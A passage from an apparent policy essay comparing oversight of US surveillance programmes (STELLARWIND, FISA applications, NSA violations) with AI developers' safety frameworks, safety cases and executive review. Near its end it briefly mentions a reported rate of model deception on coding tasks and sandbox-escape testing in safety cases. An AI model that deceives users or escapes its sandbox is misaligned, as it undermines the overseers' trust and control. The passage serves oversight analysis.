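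Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel that October. Philbin pressed hard for the White House to clear him for the programme, and Addington did so in November. Goldsmith agreed that the opinions were faulty, but he had not concluded that the programme was illegal, so he too advised Ashcroft to certify the December and January renewals. He also asked the White House to clear James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. According to his notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]" at the request, though they eventually agreed.

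In early March the three men found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting. Even if all his arguments were correct, they could not justify collection he had not analysed. Gonzales wanted a letter saying that the old opinions covered the programme. When the lawyers would not provide one, he proposed extending the programme for 30 days, and Goldsmith refused that too. Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives.

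Ashcroft was by then in intensive care. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, took a renewal to the hospital for him to sign. Comey got there first. By his account, Ashcroft told the visitors what he thought was wrong with the programme, then said that his view did not matter because Comey was the acting attorney general. The next day, Bush renewed the programme with a certification from Gonzales in place of Ashcroft's. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and within about a week Bush agreed to change the programme.

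The renewal of 11 March also redefined "acquired", Charlie Savage reported in *The New York Times* in 2015. Under the new definition, the NSA acquired metadata only when its staff searched for and retrieved a record, not when its computers gathered and stored it. By that definition, the NSA had never exceeded the earlier authorizations by storing Americans' records in bulk.

The changes Bush accepted later that month were real but limited. The table draws on the joint review and other inspector general reports that have since become public.

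| Activity | After March 2004 | Under FISA court orders from |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection of internet metadata | Stopped | July 2004 |
| Bulk collection of telephone metadata | Continued on the president's authority | May 2006 |
| Interception of international calls and emails | Continued, but only for al-Qaeda and affiliated groups | January 2007 |

Goldsmith supplied the new legal theory in an opinion of 6 May 2004. A week after the attacks of September 2001, Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Goldsmith reasoned that armies have always intercepted enemy communications, so this authorization effectively exempted such interception from FISA. He argued that even if this was doubtful, the law was ambiguous enough to read in the president's favour.

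Yoo's and Goldsmith's legal theories both allowed the NSA to wiretap without a court order. Yoo's relied on powers that Congress could not restrict. But Goldsmith's relied on a statute that applied to a specific enemy, so it did not cover surveillance of terrorists unconnected to al-Qaeda.

Internet metadata collection stopped for less than four months. The FISA court then approved it under a part of FISA written for recording the numbers a telephone dials. The NSA's inspector general later wrote, in a draft report that leaked in 2013, that the order gave the agency essentially the same authority as before, though it limited which data links the NSA could tap and how many people could see the results. The challenge changed the programme's legal basis more than the surveillance itself, but it also gave a judge power over collection that Yoo had said needed no judge's approval.

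Most of this account comes from the officials who objected. Yoo, Addington, Card and Ashcroft declined interviews or did not respond to requests. But notes that Goldsmith and Mueller took at the time support the account, and Gonzales, who was on the other side, confirmed several of the meetings.

Yoo's opinions stood for almost two years mainly because so few people could read them. A second lawyer found the gap within a few months of getting access. The lawyers who doubted the opinions at first advised Ashcroft to keep signing, and their objections changed the programme only when senior officials were ready to resign over them.

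### The participants filter

In STELLARWIND, a lawyer argued that the rules did not apply. In a more recent FBI case, it is not clear that anyone considered whether the rules applied until outsiders noticed a software feature.

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data has an advanced filter that lets staff pick a case file or a target's phone number or email address and read the target's communications. One part, the participants filter, listed everyone who had been in contact with the target and, at least in the drop-down version, how often each person appeared. Selecting a name brought up that person's messages. If the name was an American's, staff were then reading private messages selected by an American's identity, as happens in a U.S. person query.

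The FBI had not considered this a query. That view had some basis, because Bureau auditors class sorting results, searching within them and some kinds of filtering as steps taken after a query. But when NSD investigated, it concluded that each selection ran a new search of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. Because the system had not been set up to treat these selections as queries, it did not prompt users for an attorney's approval or a written reason, and it kept no record of the searches.

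NSD's lawyers have no access to the system. They sometimes watch FBI staff use it during field office reviews and training sessions, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that they have periodically discovered problematic functions this way. They learned of the participants filter in about August 2024, about four months after Congress had required approval for every U.S. person query. They promptly told the FISA court and finished their assessment in early 2025. The FBI then switched the filter off on their instructions.

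Nobody can say how many improper searches the filter produced. NSD judged that "most, but not necessarily all" would have met the legal standard, because each was narrower than the query before it. This reasoning has some merit, since an agent entitled to read all of a suspect's messages could have read the American's among them anyway. But a good reason for looking at a suspect does not always justify singling out one of the suspect's correspondents. NSD also found no sign that staff had used the filter for politically sensitive searches or purely criminal investigations, but without a log it had little chance of finding any.

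The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, argues in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable". This is correct because the FBI's published figure is a minimum, but nobody has shown that there were enough uncounted searches to alter the overall decline.

The FBI kept the filter after the classification was corrected. Engineers rebuilt it so that it logs each selection as a query and shows the usual prompts. NSD approved the new version, and the FBI turned it back on later in 2025.

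In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the FISA court described other functions that raised the same problem. The FBI system had automatic alerts that labelled items in the database and may have involved queries. One alert marked messages as empty, including some that were not. The deletion software could treat any labelled item as one that a person had reviewed, and so keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI turned off the alert for empty messages in October 2024 but could not tell which labels the alerts had created. The court thought the harm to privacy was probably small.

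An NSA system raised a harder legal question by searching Section 702 data for phone numbers and addresses that the agency had selected for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs spying outside FISA. Nobody checked that each search met the Section 702 standard, and the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The court called the government's early responses "insufficient" and asked whether the NSA could suspend the searches. The government replied that this "would significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence reports. In December 2024 its lawyers concluded that the searches had been compliant, partly because internal policies narrowed the order's definition in practice.

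The court has handled such questions better when it could ask them in advance. In 2024 Congress added information about international drug trafficking to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. The government then asked to collect it under a new certification, the annual document that authorizes a category of Section 702 surveillance. The judge appointed two outside lawyers to argue about how the new procedures should work. The government's reading of the definition turned out to be broader than it had appeared in earlier filings. In February 2025 the judge found that parts of the proposed procedures violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The government had to submit those procedures for approval, but it had no comparable duty to submit each menu in the FBI's software.

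### The secret ruling of March 2026

The court returned to filter tools a year later, on 17 March 2026. It renewed its approval of Section 702 surveillance but raised concerns about tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies used to sift the data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The opinion is classified, so the details come from press reports and people told about it.

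*The New York Times* reported that the court had ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, reasoning that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those involving one American turns the search into a U.S. person query. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this. In its unclassified talking points, the government says only that its approach "could present deficiencies" and that it had until 16 April to appeal or correct them.

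The Brennan Center, summarizing reports in the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, says that after the FBI switched off the participants filter, it kept using a similar tool, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", and that the NSA and CIA had comparable ones. If this is right, the second episode is more worrying than the first, because the Justice Department's lawyers apparently knew about a similar tool and accepted that it fell outside the rules, until a judge disagreed. In 2024 they had caught a function that they had not known about.

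Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search for Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". That definition would leave less room for creative interpretation, although someone at each agency would still have to recognize that a given button performs a search.

Exceptions to a rule also need monitoring. For example, prosecutors may still request searches solely for evidence of a crime when they are looking for material they must disclose to defendants. The American Prospect reports that searches of U.S. persons for this purpose rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Goitein suspects misuse. Two safeguards make misuse harder, because NSD told prosecutors to consult it before making these requests, and FBI technical staff run the searches instead of agents.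 But nobody has publicly explained the increase.

In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to release the March 2026 opinion within 15 days, so that senators could read it before voting on whether to renew Section 702. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the statutory deadline for publication passed on 13 September. The opinion was still secret when EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. Section 702 lapsed in the meantime, and the public still does not know how the court defined the central term in the rules.

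### Intelligence legalism

Legal scholars disagree about whether it helps to give lawyers so much influence over intelligence work. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, called the arrangement "intelligence legalism" in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). She meant a system in which the main limits on spying have the status of law, a court enforces some of them, and lawyers hold considerable power inside the agencies.

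Schlanger thought the NSA took compliance with the law seriously, despite its frequent violations. She objected that asking whether surveillance is lawful tends to displace asking whether it is wise. The Constitution and FISA set minimum protections and are not designed to strike the best balance between security and privacy. Once a lawyer has approved a programme, however, officials feel less need to justify it in other ways. She wanted agencies to have staff whose job was to argue for privacy even where the law allowed surveillance.

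STELLARWIND partly supports her view. The officials who clashed in 2004 argued mainly about legal authority, and they settled the argument by finding a different authority. The CIA never systematically assessed how effective the programme was. Hayden, who was not a lawyer, made one of the few recorded decisions to do less than the lawyers allowed. The first authorization permitted the NSA to intercept calls entirely within the United States. Hayden said he had not realized this until Addington mentioned it, and that he then told Addington the NSA would not do it, partly because it was a foreign intelligence agency.

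Goldsmith has a more favourable view of lawyers. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that presidents after 2001 faced unusually close scrutiny from government lawyers, inspectors general, courts, journalists and advocacy groups. Officials want legal cover before they take risks, so a lawyer who refuses to give it can stop them. Lawyers also know that outsiders may eventually read their opinions. His own refusal in March 2004 is good evidence that lawyers can stop officials, but weaker evidence that outside scrutiny affects lawyers, because secrecy kept most of those outsiders away from STELLARWIND for years.

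Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor who has worked in the Pentagon's legal office, is more doubtful. *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (2021) describes a system that relies heavily on lawyers inside the executive branch. These lawyers work for the officials whose plans they judge. They often judge them in secret, and courts seldom review their conclusions. Hathaway believes law can constrain such decisions but wants stronger checks from outside the executive branch.

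The history of the filter tools fits her account best. It took lawyers outside the FBI to identify the first tool as a problem. If the press reports are accurate, those lawyers then accepted a similar tool, and only the court objected. Having lawyers who were independent of the people doing the work helped, but the lawyers' decisions still needed independent review.

### Which AI models need review

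AI developers have fewer statutes to interpret, but their safety frameworks depend on similar judgements. They have to decide whether a model is new enough to need a review, and whether its abilities have crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. Technical staff and executives have made most of these decisions so far. Lawyers now have good reason to take part, because under California's law, deciding that a model has crossed a threshold may create a legal duty.

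In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google each cited how they had classified a new model to explain why it had no safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without the report that usually accompanies its major models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Google told the same site that it had not yet published a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. Google said it had tested the model, and it published a report some weeks after the release. Both classifications were defensible, and OpenAI did have more capable models than GPT-4.1. But each company chose the label that determined what it had to publish.

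OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to settle such questions in advance. It covers new frontier models, AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. The last category is awkward because staff have to test an update to know whether the framework requires them to test it.

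In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, *Fortune* reported. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it did not think this model could. OpenAI may well have meant that, but it was interpreting its own rule after the release, in a way that excused the release.

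The FBI's experience suggests that disputes like this will be common, and that outsiders will hear only about the ones that leave a public trace. The Midas Project could complain because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's rating. A change to a system that only employees use leaves no such trace. To find an omission there, a reviewer would have to watch staff at work, as NSD's lawyers did, because the omission would not show up in the assessments that staff submit.

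### Deciding that a threshold has been met

Anthropic has at times treated models as dangerous before it was sure that they were. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The FBI, by contrast, treated its filter as outside the rules until somebody showed that the rules covered it.

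Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research has been harder to apply. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests for this ability had become too easy to be informative, and it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinions were relevant because they used the model every day, but they also worked for the company that a different answer would have burdened.

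On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its current threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration.

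Five days earlier, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The timing suggests that the assessment influenced the company's decision, but Anthropic could have already been moving towards the same decision.

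Acting on an expectation is the cautious choice, because a company that waits for proof may get it only after the danger has arrived. But Anthropic's promise of a full external review depends partly on whether a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold because of models it has not yet built, it is unclear whether any existing model has crossed it. Anthropic will have to settle that question by interpreting its own policy.

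### Rewriting the thresholds

Developers can also change the rule itself, and they did so repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged relaxing them and judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

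The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by certain employees with access to the systems that run the models. It made this change about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. In February 2026 it retreated from its promise to pause development, and OpenAI began its next rewrite in August.

Some revisions tightened the rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only by its own staff. Early frameworks were partly guesswork, and a developer that learns more about a danger ought to update its rules. The timing of a change is therefore more informative than the number of changes. A company that revises a threshold long before any model approaches it is probably correcting a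 mistake, but a company that does so a few days before the threshold would have restricted it needs to give a better explanation.

In 2004, the White House could keep most of STELLARWIND only after its lawyers found a new legal theory, and it needed a judge's approval to restart collecting internet metadata. An AI developer that finds its own threshold inconvenient can change it more easily, by publishing a new version of its framework, which California's law then requires it to follow.

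## Chains of sign-off and the checking of facts

A request can go to the right office and still contain false statements. When the FBI asks the FISA court for an order to wiretap a particular person, a process separate from Section 702, the judge has to take most of the facts on trust. The FBI therefore checks the facts itself, and a chain of officials approves the application before it reaches the court. Three reports on this system from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), published between 2019 and 2021, show in detail that some of the signatures gave little assurance that the facts were right.

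### The Woods Procedures

In November 2000 the FISA court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from the FBI's counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) sets out the steps. A lawyer in NSD drafts the application using information from the agent running the case. The agent then compiles a Woods File, which must contain a document supporting every factual claim. If the application says that the target flew abroad in March, for example, the file might include an airline record. The file must also include the results of database searches showing whether the target has ever been an FBI informant or the subject of a criminal investigation. When a claim comes from an informant,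 someone responsible for that informant must confirm what the application says about the informant's reliability. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and for each renewal the agent must recheck the old facts and check the new ones.

The agent signs a form stating that the file supports every claim in the application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form, and so does a programme manager at headquarters, who verifies any facts that only headquarters can confirm. Until July 2021 this manager also swore to the court that the application was true, usually without knowing the case in depth. The FBI's director or deputy director then certifies the application, and the attorney general or another senior Justice Department official approves it. About ten officials sign off before the application reaches the judge, counting the lawyers and managers who approve the agent's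 original request, and nearly all of them depend on what the agent put in the file.

### The Carter Page applications

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FISA court approved four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Few FBI investigations have had more attention from the Bureau's leaders. FBI Director James Comey certified the first application, and Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates approved it.

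DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. Several involved evidence that the FBI had but did not pass on. The applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for a research firm that Democrats were paying. They also overstated his record as a source. Steele's FBI handler later said he would not have approved that description, but nobody had shown it to him. In early 2017 Steele's main source contradicted him on important points in interviews with the FBI. The Bureau kept using Steele's reports in the renewals without telling the court about this.

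The FBI also left out Page's history with the CIA. In August 2016 the CIA had told the FBI that Page was its approved contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had described to it some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The NSD lawyer drafting the first application asked about this relationship, but the case agent answered that it was too old to matter, and the lawyer left it out. Another NSD official asked whether Steele had political backers, which led to a footnote about them. Reviewers could therefore improve an application by asking questions, if the people below them answered accurately.

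Before the last renewal, in June 2017, the supervisor who would swear to the application wanted written confirmation of whether Page had been a CIA source. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, obtained an email from the CIA about Page, inserted words saying he was "not a source", and forwarded it. The supervisor accepted the email and signed. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement, although he said he had believed the added words were true. The supervisor was right to ask for a document but received it through a colleague instead of directly from the CIA.

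DOJ OIG found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled the court, though it did not consider their explanations satisfactory. On 17 December 2019, eight days after the report came out, the FISA court ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications accurate. The government proposed 12 changes, then added more after a court-appointed outside lawyer judged them insufficient. In March 2020 the court barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from helping to prepare applications. By then the Justice Department had concluded that at least two of the four applications lacked probable cause, the legal basis for wiretapping Page.

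### Twenty-nine other applications

The Page case might have been an exception, so the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, had his staff check other applications. They visited eight FBI field offices of different sizes, which had submitted more than 700 applications concerning Americans between October 2014 and September 2019. They chose 29, with roughly the FBI's usual mix of terrorism and espionage cases. The sample was not random, so the results do not give an error rate for the whole FBI.

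The *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz 2020) reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the 29 applications. In three of those cases, it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 files all had problems. On average, the auditors found about 20 claims per application that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not support at all. One application had about 65 such claims. Some agents also said they checked only the new facts in a renewal, which the rules forbid.

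The FBI resolved some of these preliminary findings by locating evidence outside the Woods Files. At the court's order, FBI lawyers and NSD reviewed all 29 applications again and reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of them. In another 209 instances, the FBI's records supported the claim, but the agent had not put the right document in the file.

| Type of error reported to the court | Number |
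|---|---|
| Application differed from the source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Information attributed to the wrong source | 15 |
| Material error | 4 |

An error is "material" if it could influence the judge's decision on probable cause. In one of the four, the application cited the target's remarks supporting an organisation but left out evidence that the target had made them to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

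The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors, including these four, had undermined the case for surveillance. This is a reasonable point in the FBI's favour. The department initially reported errors in 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual claims in the first 14 applications, or about 2.4 percent. Most long documents would probably do no better if auditors compared every sentence with its source. One field office complained that creating "picture perfect Woods binders" was distracting agents from the facts that mattered.

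DOJ OIG objected that the FBI's public statements played down the errors. In July 2020 the FBI said the non-material errors included minor misspellings and slightly wrong dates, but 124 of the 201 it had reported by then were neither. One application said a target had returned from the foreign country that worried investigators, but the file showed that the target had returned from a different continent. The FBI and NSD denied tolerating errors and said they had discussed materiality because the court had ordered them to.

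The field offices were also poor judges of their own errors. In 30 instances they told the auditors that a statement was not an error, but NSD later decided that it was. One office dismissed as "subjective" a problem that NSD later classified as a material omission. If the field offices had made the final decision, the court would have heard about fewer errors.

The FBI also searched for the Woods Files required for more than 7,000 applications dating from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 were missing or incomplete, including the four from the sample. In November 2020 the Bureau told the court that it had accounted for all of its Woods Files, but it did not say how many its staff had needed to repair or recreate.

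### What an extra signature adds

If five people review an application and each independently catches half of the errors, only about 3 percent of the errors will get past all five. But if the last four assume that the first has done the job and sign without looking, half of the errors will remain, and the form will still have five signatures.

The FBI's process was closer to the second case. The supervisor was supposed to confirm that the Woods File supported every claim, but FBI policy did not say how to do this or record it. In most files, the auditors found no trace of the supervisor's review except a signature. They could not tell whether any particular supervisor had read the file, but the number of errors made them doubt that many had done so carefully. Supervisors also knew the cases well, and DOJ OIG warned that this familiarity could lead people to accept a claim because it fitted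 what they already believed.

Officials further up had even less information. The programme manager at headquarters relied on the field office, the director relied on the programme manager's work, and the judge relied on the government's sworn statement. Each could reasonably think that someone closer to the evidence had checked it. A long chain may make people less careful, since a supervisor who expects NSD's lawyers to catch mistakes has less reason to spend a day comparing documents, though the audits did not test this.

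Two sets of later reviews should have exposed the problem. FBI lawyers checked a few applications from each field office every year, and NSD checked at least one from each of 25 to 30 offices. Horowitz's staff read 34 of the resulting reports, which covered 42 applications. The reports recorded about 390 problems in 39 of those applications and classified none as material. FBI headquarters used its own lawyers' reports only to confirm that the reviews had taken place, and nobody there analysed them to find out whether the Woods Procedures were working.

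The reviewers had also told field offices in advance which applications they would check, which gave agents time to find missing documents. *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, argues that such reviews test whether the paperwork is accurate, not whether agents followed the procedure before applying. It suggests that reviewers collect the files without notice, then visit the office to look for evidence outside those files. NSD has since said it will stop giving notice.

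Unannounced visits would still not have revealed the worst failures in the Page case. A Woods File covers only the sources for claims the application makes, so it doesn't show what the agent knew and left out. An application that omits important evidence could therefore mislead the judge even if a Woods review found no errors in it.

According to emptywheel's *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020), the first Page application contained eight claims that its Woods File did not support, and the last contained 16. Applications in Horowitz's preliminary sample averaged about 20. The counting methods may have differed, but on this measure the Page applications looked ordinary. Yet at least two of them were invalid, largely because of omissions. The audits of the other 29 applications did not search for omitted evidence, so they cannot show how many had the same defect.

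NSD began checking applications for omissions in May 2020. In these "completeness reviews", its lawyers search for information the FBI held that the judge should have seen. The reviews covered 42 applications in the six months to February 2021. NSD officials said the work took a lot of time but had already proved useful.

The FBI tightened its own rules in July 2021. Agents must now mark each factual claim that needs a supporting document, and supervisors must compare every claim with its document. Supervisors must also attest that NSD has received any information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. The agent who knows the case, rather than the programme manager, now normally swears to the application. All 29 applications in the audit predate these changes, so the audit cannot show whether the changes worked.

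DOJ OIG also wanted the FBI to consider having someone outside the investigation verify the file before the application went to court. Margulies proposes a similar check, a "red team" of senior officials who would review each request from scratch. The FBI gave the question of independent verification to its new Office of Internal Auditing. That office has had more than a dozen vacancies at a time, and in March 2025 its staff learned that they would join another division.

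### Safety cases and executive approval

The system card that an AI developer publishes when it releases a model describes the tests that staff ran and what they found. Risk reports and safety cases base their arguments on such results. Senior executives approve the most important of these documents or base decisions on them, and like the FBI's director, they see mainly what their staff have written.

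In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Several senior leaders would review the safety case, including a research director or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). Leaders in charge of a training run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

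By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Before and during staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse by customers and harmful behaviour by the model.

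Holding several reviews is better than holding one just before release, when a refusal would be most disruptive. The vetoes are a smaller improvement than they sound, because officials in the FBI's chain could also refuse to sign. A third veto helps only if the person holding it knows something the other two don't. The head of safety may well have separate sources of information. But if all three leaders read only the same safety case, a test result missing from it will mislead all of them.

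Making leaders answer for the safety case gives them a reason to read it closely, but also a reason to prefer a document with few recorded doubts. The effect will depend on whether OpenAI penalizes leaders for problems they report or only for problems they miss.

IT之家's account lists the leaders who can stop a training run but does not mention anyone whose job is to compare each claim in the safety case with the underlying test results. The FBI at least gave that job to named people, though they often did it badly. The most common error in the 29 applications was a statement that did not match its source, and AI developers make the same kind of mistake. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart in its presentation gave the model's rate of deception on coding tasks as 50 percent, while its written announcement gave 16.5 percent, *The Verge* reported. Nobody had a motive to let the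 error through, since it made the model look worse than it was, but everyone who approved the presentation still missed it.

Matching numbers to test logs is the easier part of checking a safety case. If a safety case claims that a model cannot break out of its sandbox because it failed 40 times, a checker can confirm the failures from the logs. The checker must then judge whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the model was trying, which no document can settle. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. A Woods File for a safety case would therefore have to include the reasons for thinking that each test supports the conclusion.

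Omissions are likely to be the more serious problem at AI developers too. Evaluation teams run many tests and must choose which to report. They may leave out a worrying result because they think a faulty test caused it, much as the case agent thought Page's work with the CIA was too old to matter. They may often be right, but the executive who approves the document will not know there was a decision to make, and tracing every published claim to its evidence will not reveal the omission.

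Anthropic's internal critiques of its risk reports, by colleagues and by Claude, come closer to looking for what is missing. Their value depends on what the critic has access to, because a person or AI model that sees only the draft can find a weak argument but will rarely discover an unreported test. METR, which challenged part of the August report, had seen internal data.

Developers will also have to decide which errors matter. For the FBI's errors, NSD made that decision from outside the Bureau. When someone finds a mistake in a developer's safety case after training has begun, the company will usually decide whether the mistake would have changed the outcome. The executives best placed to judge this will often be the ones who approved the safety case, and admitting that an error was material could mean stopping a training run they had allowed.

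## Reporting one's own violations to an overseer

A judge who approves surveillance based on the government's account of the facts also depends on the government to tell the court later if that account was wrong. Rule 13(a) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) requires the government to correct any false statement or important omission in its filings. Rule 13(b) requires it to disclose any surveillance that broke the law or went beyond what the court had approved. In both cases, the government must write to the judge "immediately" after it discovers the problem, explaining what happened, what it is changing, and what it proposes to do with any information it should not have.

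The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court relies on the government to report its own violations because the court has no investigators. In a 2013 letter to Senator Patrick Leahy, the court described a bench of eleven federal trial judges, one of whom is on duty in Washington each week with help from staff attorneys and clerks. The judges can order officials to answer questions, but the judges have to know what to ask. *FISA Violations*, a summary of declassified incidents, concludes that the court cannot verify compliance for itself.

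The duty also applies only once the government "discovers" a violation, so it doesn't cover one that nobody has recognized as a violation. The FBI's participants filter went unreported for this reason until NSD's lawyers noticed it. Three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2017, show how long a violation can last when the people who could recognize it fail to, or recognize it but don't report it.

### The alert list

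In May 2006 the FISA court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA bulk records of who called whom. Nearly all the records concerned people not suspected of anything. Judge Reggie Walton later wrote that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court issued the orders because the government swore that it needed the records to find terrorists and promised strict limits on searching them. An analyst could search only with a phone number that met the standard of "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that specific facts linked the number to a terrorist group.

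Every day the NSA's computers also compared the new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers and notified analysts of any match. In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA said the list held 3,980 numbers and every foreign number on it had met the standard. It repeated this description in similar words in every later report, up to December 2008.

The description was false. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) explains that the list contained any number that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. On 15 January 2009 it held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them (about 11 percent) had met the standard. The NSA had therefore broken the court's orders every day for more than two and a half years.

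Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009, and the government notified the court six days later. Judge Walton then ordered the government to name every executive branch official who had known what was on the list and to say when each had found out.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that some staff had believed the restriction applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases, not to records as they arrived. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when and where to store the records, so this reading could have let it avoid the rule whenever it liked. The agency's lawyers had also approved the use of unchecked numbers. The NSA said this was unsurprising, because its other surveillance programmes worked in a similar way.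 To Walton, this suggested that the NSA had treated the phone records like data from programmes that the court did not supervise.

A lawyer in the NSA general counsel's office drafted the first false report and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". None of them corrected it, and later reports repeated its errors. The NSA later concluded that the reviewers had understood the report's terms differently without realizing it, and that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

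The alert list was one of several violations that came to light that winter:

| Reported to the court | Violation |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2008 | Over five days in April, 31 analysts searched the records without realizing it, using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked |
| 11 December 2008 | One analyst, who had not installed the corrected software, searched with five unchecked numbers |
| 15 January 2009 | Most numbers on the alert list did not meet the standard |
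| 26 January 2009 | Two analysts searched with 280 unchecked numbers, despite the corrected software and new training |
| 26 February 2009 | A second automated tool had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006 |

The government argued in February that it had installed new technical safeguards and that the court did not need to do anything more. Walton disagreed because the previous software fix had not worked. He pointed out that nobody inside or outside the NSA could yet say with confidence whether the agency was following the rules.

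Judge Reggie Walton's order of 2 March 2009 let the NSA keep collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them without the court's approval for each search. If a life was in immediate danger, the government could search first, provided it told the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, it had to finish a full review of its systems, show through testing that its fixes worked, and have the FBI's director describe the programme's value under oath. The court restored normal access that September.

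Walton was less severe with a parallel programme for internet metadata. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (June 2009)*, the court kept renewing it through the spring of 2009 despite compliance problems, and added new reporting requirements in June.

### Bundled messages

The second case concerned "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which the NSA intercepts internet traffic as it crosses the main networks. The court first approved this in 2008, understanding that the NSA would collect individual messages sent to or from a target, and certain messages "about" a target, which contained the target's email address or a similar identifier.

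On 2 May 2011, less than two weeks after it began filing for its annual renewals, the government sent the court a letter entitled "Clarification". In it, the government disclosed that the NSA's equipment collected whole internet "transactions", each of which could contain many separate messages. A page showing someone's inbox, for example, might travel across the network as a single transaction. If one message on the page mentioned a target, the NSA collected them all, including messages between Americans who had nothing to do with the target. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved the collection.

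Judge John Bates, who took the case, spent the next five months finding out what this meant. He sent the government written questions, met Justice Department officials and held a hearing. The government twice asked for more time, and the NSA kept collecting under the old approvals while he waited.

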